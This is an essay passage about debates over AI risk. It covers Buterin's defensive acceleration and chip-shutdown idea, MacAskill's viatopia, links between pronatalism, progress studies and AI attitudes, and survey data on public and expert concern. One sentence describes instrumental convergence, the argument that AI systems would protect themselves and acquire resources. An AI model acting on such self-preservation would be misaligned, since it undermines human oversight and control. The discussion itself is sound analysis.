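In a November 2023 essay responding to Andreessen, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to avoid choosing between speed and control. He agreed that technology has made life much better and that stopping it would be a mistake, but he thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He argued that people should hurry to develop technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software with mathematical proofs of security. He called this approach d/acc, where the *d* stands for "defensive" and "decentralised".

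Buterin's idea appeals to people who fear both catastrophe and tyranny because good defences reduce the need for central control. If air filters stopped most infections, a government would have less reason to watch every biology laboratory. In terms of Bostrom's urn, Buterin wants inventors to draw the protective balls first. Toner thinks this is a good bet, although she can't easily match it to any of Postrel's five principles.

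Defensive acceleration works only if the defence is ready in time. It is easy to say what would protect people from a virus, but much harder to say what would protect them from a superintelligence that wanted to harm them. Someone also has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and many can be used for both attack and defence. A program that finds security flaws, for example, helps people who want to exploit them as well as people who want to fix them.

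Buterin evidently saw that defence might not be enough. In a second essay, in January 2025, he suggested legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed a weekly approval. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. This is an ingenious safeguard against favouritism, but the default is wrong for anyone who fears a permanent halt, because a single body could prolong the shutdown by refusing to sign.

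### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill, whose warnings about stagnation count against this claim, discusses where society should be heading in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*. He rejects utopias because every generation's ideal society has looked bad to later ones. He also rejects simply fixing the most urgent problem first, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need some way to rank them. His alternative is "viatopia", a state of society that is on course for a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like, much as a teenager can get a good education before she knows what career she wants.

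A viatopia would be rich and knowledgeable, with very little risk of catastrophe. It would keep many possible futures open and help better arguments to win over time. MacAskill also gives a numerical definition, under which a society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go. By that definition alone, a society with a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would qualify, but his separate requirement of very low risk rules it out.

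Viatopia generalises an earlier proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. In a "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe and then take its time to work out what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. Hanson called this a "crazy bad idea" because only a powerful world government could stop people from acting while the discussion went on. Viatopia partly avoids this objection. MacAskill no longer assumes the reflection must be long, since superintelligence could speed up the thinking, and he treats it as only one possible form of viatopia.

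Part of the objection still holds, because MacAskill wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions, and Postrel's readers will want to know who would keep it stable. A commenter on the essay doubts that humanity could ever agree on such a plan. MacAskill mentions a version that would need less agreement, the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" of many separate communities, each with its own way of life, which people may leave whenever they like. Even there, somebody would have to stop one community from building a weapon that could destroy the rest.

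## Whether outlook predicts attitudes to AI risk

People who call AI safety advocates stasists assume that attitudes to AI follow from a wider outlook, so that pessimists about civilisation fear the technology and believers in progress welcome it. The argument that a declining society should gamble on AI implies nearly the opposite, because it gives pessimists a reason to want AI soon. Andreessen fits the first pattern, while Thiel and Hanson fit the second. Almost anyone who worries about decline will fit one of the two, so a few striking examples are weak evidence for either.

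### Seven positions

The table compares Yudkowsky's position with six others in the debate. Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, is US director of ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Geoffrey Miller is an American psychology professor, and Paul Kingsnorth is an English novelist and Orthodox Christian. Jason Crawford founded Roots of Progress, and Malcolm and Simone Collins are a married couple who campaign for larger families.

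| | Birth rates | Technology in general | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Play no part in his case for a ban | Wants longer lives and more intelligent people | Would almost certainly kill everyone |
| Musk | Thinks their fall could end civilisation | Builds rockets, electric cars and brain implants | Has put the risk of annihilation at 10 to 20 per cent, but develops it himself |
| Leahy | Alarmed, and unsure of the cause | Thinks dating apps and social media do great harm | Wants to make creating superintelligence a crime |
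| Miller | Wants more marriages and children | Accepts AI built for one narrow purpose | Puts the risk of doom well over 50 per cent and wants a global shutdown |
| Kingsnorth | Writes more about lost roots and faith | Thinks it cuts people off from place, past and prayer | A spiritual danger that people should refuse |
| Crawford | Wants a larger population | Thinks it has greatly improved human life | Poses real risks that people can solve |
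| The Collinses | Expect collapse if nothing changes | Want embryo selection and artificial wombs | Think the fears resemble past panics |

Kingsnorth and Crawford fit the first rule well, and Leahy and Miller fit it roughly. The Collinses fit the second. Yudkowsky fits neither, because he admires technology but wants AI stopped, and neither does Musk, who fears AI but is building it. All of them are well known partly because their views are unusual, so the table can show which combinations are possible but not how common they are.

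### Transhumanists who want AI halted

Yudkowsky is a transhumanist, which means he thinks people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. In a 2007 essay, he argued that this is ordinary humanism without an arbitrary cut-off. It is good to pull a child off a railway line and to cure a sick 45-year-old, and he saw no age at which saving a life stops being good. On that view, human extinction would be an enormous loss. He fears AI because he thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want what people want, and a person can accept or reject that claim without changing their opinion of vaccines or nuclear power.

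Liron Shapira, a podcaster who broadly agrees with Yudkowsky, puts the chance of AI doom at 50 per cent. Yet in his *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term. The two beliefs are compatible if AI stays useful until it becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

Optimists about growth can also disagree with Yudkowsky without expecting AI to be weak. Erdil and Besiroglu, who made the case for explosive growth, belong to Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they and a colleague reject Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They also say that Yudkowsky is a central figure for AI safety advocates but that no single argument unites them, which is a good reason not to infer the group's outlook from his.

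### Alarm about births and about AI

Leahy became widely known in 2026 for a video clip about childlessness. He said that none of his friends had children and asked how badly one has to abuse a mammal to get that result. Thompson quotes him as blaming technology, social media and AI in the clip. He was much more careful in a later interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, where he said that he was no fertility expert, that falling births correlate with almost everything, and that the cause is "shockingly unclear".

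The second answer is better. A circle of AI researchers aged about thirty is a poor sample, because highly educated people tend to have children late. His comparison with zoo animals is also weaker than it sounds, since he admits that some species breed readily in captivity while pandas barely breed even with excellent care. The fertility rate in Kazakhstan, his example of a country where births are rising again, has fallen since 2021 after a long recovery.

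Both of his worries involve the same complaint about power. He argues that dating apps changed how young people meet, and that social media companies decide which political speech gets attention, though nobody voted for either. He fears that AI companies will also decide, without a vote, whether machines replace people. But he would leave medical systems such as AlphaFold alone, and he is open to superintelligence if several generations of scientists can first learn to control it, so he isn't quite a pessimist about civilisation.

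Miller (2025) supports a similar policy for more conservative reasons. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, he told an audience of American conservatives that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. His argument about marriage bears on births. He argued that an artificial partner could share every interest and never tire of listening, so after enough young people had tried one, no human would seem worth marrying. He objects to AI that competes with spouses, but he advises a start-up that uses AI to match men and women who want children.

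The speech is weak evidence of how outlook affects beliefs about AI, because Miller chose his arguments to suit the audience. People who agree on a ban can evidently disagree about much else, including who their allies are. In the speech, Miller attacked "Rationalists", a community that includes many of the people who first worked on AI risk, for treating superintelligence as a god. A reader who sympathised with his aim replied that this would make conservatives distrust the researchers who know most about the danger. Miller answered that stigmatising everyone who builds such systems is the main means available.

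People can also fear AI because they worry about families, even if they don't believe machines will kill people. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* expects AI to lower births more than it raises them, as it says several earlier technologies did. It notes that AI can solve new mathematical problems, but no robot can replace a babysitter. If that gap lasts, AI will disrupt parents' jobs and relationships long before it helps with the most tiring part of having children.

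### How timing links the two worries

In *Malcolm Collins's Shortform*, Collins called falling birth rates a big deal, "assuming we solve AI alignment" (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend). A reader replied that birth rates are mostly irrelevant if powerful AI arrives soon, because AI will either leave nobody alive to have children or, if it goes well, be able to deal with a shrinking population.

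How soon people expect powerful AI could weaken any link between fear of decline and fear of AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI will transform the world before depopulation does much damage. Birth rates then matter in the other 30 per cent of cases. If she raises her estimate to 90 per cent, they matter in only 10 per cent, so her worry about them should shrink by two thirds, whether she expects AI to cure ageing or to kill everyone. A survey that didn't ask about timing would miss this effect.

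The reader's argument does not affect the moral case for more births. *Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, questions why a shortage of young workers would matter if AI reduces the demand for work, and relies instead on the view that most lives are worth living.

### Progress studies

Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen proposed the field of progress studies in The Atlantic in July 2019. They wanted researchers to find out which people, institutions and policies produce unusual advances, and how to bring about more such advances. They compared the field to medicine, which aims to treat patients as well as understand them. Historians and economists replied that they had studied such questions for decades. Progress studies became more of a movement than an academic discipline. Its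 organizations include Roots of Progress, the magazine Works in Progress and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

Its members share a progress narrative but have no common policy on AI. In March 2023 Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where such a large change will lead, but that people should go ahead with AI anyway. In an essay a few months later, Crawford called for "solutionism", which means taking the dangers seriously and expecting to overcome them through work. The Institute for Progress has proposed public projects that would use AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and disease, an approach similar to Buterin's defensive acceleration.

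Crawford's favourite example is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat because natural deposits of nitrogen fertiliser were running out. Crookes also told chemists to find a way of taking nitrogen from the air, and in the next two decades Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch did so on an industrial scale. The case resembles the warning about the ozone layer, but it is a limited guide to AI because a fertiliser shortage would have developed over years, and chemists could have tried again after each failure. Yudkowsky expects that people would have no chance to try again after a first failure with a superintelligence. He and Crawford both think well of technology, and they disagree largely about whether people will get a second attempt.

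### Pronatalism

Pronatalism is the belief that a society should encourage people to have children, through incentives or cultural pressure. Baxter, in *The strangest members of Trump's inner circle have more power*, describes the Collinses as part of a small but growing American movement that wants to prevent civilisational collapse this way. The couple drafted an executive order for the Trump administration, written by Simone Collins with some help from AI, that would give medals to women with six or more children. They oppose both bribing people to have children and restricting reproductive rights to force them. They use genetic tests to choose among their embryos, whereas many religious pronatalists object to discarding embryos at all.

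Musk gave the movement its best-known slogan in 2022, when he posted that civilisation would "die with a whimper in adult diapers" if births kept falling. He also calls population collapse a bigger danger than global warming. That is doubtful for the next few decades, because the world's population will probably still be growing.

Critics suspect that pronatalists want more babies from some groups than from others, as fascist governments did in the 1930s when they rewarded mothers of large families from favoured groups. HOPE not hate's *Breed or Die*, an undercover investigation by a British anti-racist group, alleges that the Collinses have developed links with far-right activists. The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* criticises the Collinses' data-driven approach to parenting and reports that a journalist saw Malcolm Collins hit his two-year-old in the face.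 These criticisms don't address whether a shrinking population is harmful. Spears and Geruso also worry about depopulation, and they defend women's freedom to choose.

Pronatalists disagree about AI as much as progress writers do. In *Did Woke 2.0 Already Fail?* (Collins and Collins), the couple call "Luddites" of both left and right a liability, and in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, they compare the fear of AI to earlier doomsday predictions. But in the episode *What Does A Birth Rate Collapse Future Look Like?*, they imagine machines maintaining the roads of almost empty cities while drones guard the buildings, and Simone Collins thinks AI will in some ways make things worse faster.

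They also want to influence how AI turns out. *Is Religion the Answer to AI Alignment?* presents a "covenant" that Malcolm Collins wrote for AI systems to adopt. Under it, they would judge actions by how much they help humanity's descendants, biological or artificial, and respect the autonomy of any group that does not threaten others. He expects future populations to be more religious, and hopes that machines can avoid a war with large-family communities by cooperating with them. There is no evidence that reading this text would make an AI safer. But writing it implies a belief that AI behaviour could go wrong, so the couple's disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how hard the problem is.

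Pronatalism and efforts to reduce AI risk have shared a donor. In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly finances work on catastrophic risks such as AI, recommended a grant of $482,000 to the Collinses' organisation. Someone who cares about humanity's distant future can easily support both causes.

### What the public thinks

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34 per cent across the countries were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, where half of adults were more concerned than excited, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent.

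Comparing countries gives little reason to think that low fertility changes how people feel about AI. South Korea has about half the American fertility rate and less than a third of the American share of adults worried about AI, possibly because people in a shrinking country welcome machines that could do the missing workers' jobs. But Italy's fertility rate is also very low, at about 1.2, and Italians are as worried as Americans. Other factors could explain South Korea's low share. The country earns a lot from selling the memory chips that AI runs on, and East Asian respondents tend to choose middle answers in surveys. Most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited.

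Even a strong correlation between countries would not show that the people who worry about decline are the ones who welcome or fear AI. In a country with few births, the AI enthusiasts might be young engineers who never think about the population. Pew also didn't ask about extinction, so someone might be concerned because of jobs, fake videos or cheating at school. The results of polls that do ask about extinction depend heavily on the wording, partly because a person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. Miller told his audience that about a quarter of the public think superintelligence could cause extinction this century, while YouGov found in 2025 that 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

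Politics doesn't explain much of the difference either, at least in the United States. In 2021 about 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. The Collinses describe hostility to AI as a new left-wing movement. They base this on an AI model's analysis of posts on X, in which anti-AI posts by left-wing users far outnumbered traditional "woke" ones. But the people who post most about politics are a small minority, and Pew's random samples are much better evidence about everyone else. Both findings could be true if left-wing users post more about a worry that right-wing voters share.

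### What goes with fear of AI

Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues came closest to measuring outlook in a 2023 study of 3,524 American adults. They asked about six uses of AI and looked for the values that best explained the answers. General risk aversion, scepticism about technology, and views on individual freedom and equality all mattered. So a broad attitude to technology helps to predict attitudes to AI, as the critics of safety advocates would expect. But this is partly circular, because someone who already dislikes AI may call herself sceptical of technology for that reason.

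Attitudes to AI also vary with whom people trust. In a study published in 2022, Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway surveyed about 300 British adults. Those who trusted other people more were more positive about AI's benefits, while those who distrusted corporations were more negative about AI overall. The sample was small, but the result fits Leahy's complaint. He thinks highly of science but poorly of the companies that sell it. A survey that placed him on a single scale from optimist to pessimist would miss the distinction that seems to matter most to him.

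Concern about AI differs much more between AI experts and the public than between supporters of different parties. In surveys that Pew published in April 2025, 51 per cent of American adults but only 15 per cent of AI experts were more concerned than excited. Knowing more about AI might make people less worried, but it is just as possible that people who like AI choose to work on it, or that people who earn their living from AI find it hard to fear.

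AI researchers often feel both hope and fear about AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Most of the researchers contacted did not reply, so these shares could be off, but simply dividing researchers into optimists and pessimists would still misdescribe much of the field.

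Specific beliefs about AI seem to separate experts better than general outlook does. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they fell into two clusters. Those in one saw AI as a tool people can control, and those in the other saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas from safety research. Only 21 per cent of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. Familiarity with such ideas could cause worry, or worried people could read more about safety.

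The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people debate AI risk to try to find the source of their disagreement. Neither side changed its estimate much. The people concerned about AI ended with a median estimate of 20 per cent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 per cent. But when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics said 30 per cent and the concerned group 40. The sceptics mainly doubted that a catastrophe would come this century, and they weren't especially cheerful about the long-run future.

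### From correlation to influence

All these studies compare people at one time, so they can't show that an outlook causes an attitude to AI. Experiments can show what changes people's minds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative feelings about the technology, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar claim in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe, but participants were much more concerned about immediate harms such as bias, and the headlines didn't reduce that concern.

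So Sacks is right that warnings can have an effect, but they are unlikely to be the main reason Americans dislike AI. The share who were mainly concerned about it had already reached 37 per cent in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It jumped to 52 per cent in 2023 and has hardly moved since. The jump came when millions of people first tried a chatbot and prominent researchers first warned in the newspapers of human extinction, so the timing can't show how much each contributed.

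None of these surveys asked people whether they thought their civilisation was declining, the belief that both rules start from. The Dutch panel that Ivanova and Balbo used would suit a proper test because it already records how people expect the next generation to live. If researchers added questions about AI, they could see whether people who grow more pessimistic about society later become more afraid of AI, or more willing to gamble on it. They would also need to ask how soon people expect powerful AI and whether they trust the companies that build it.
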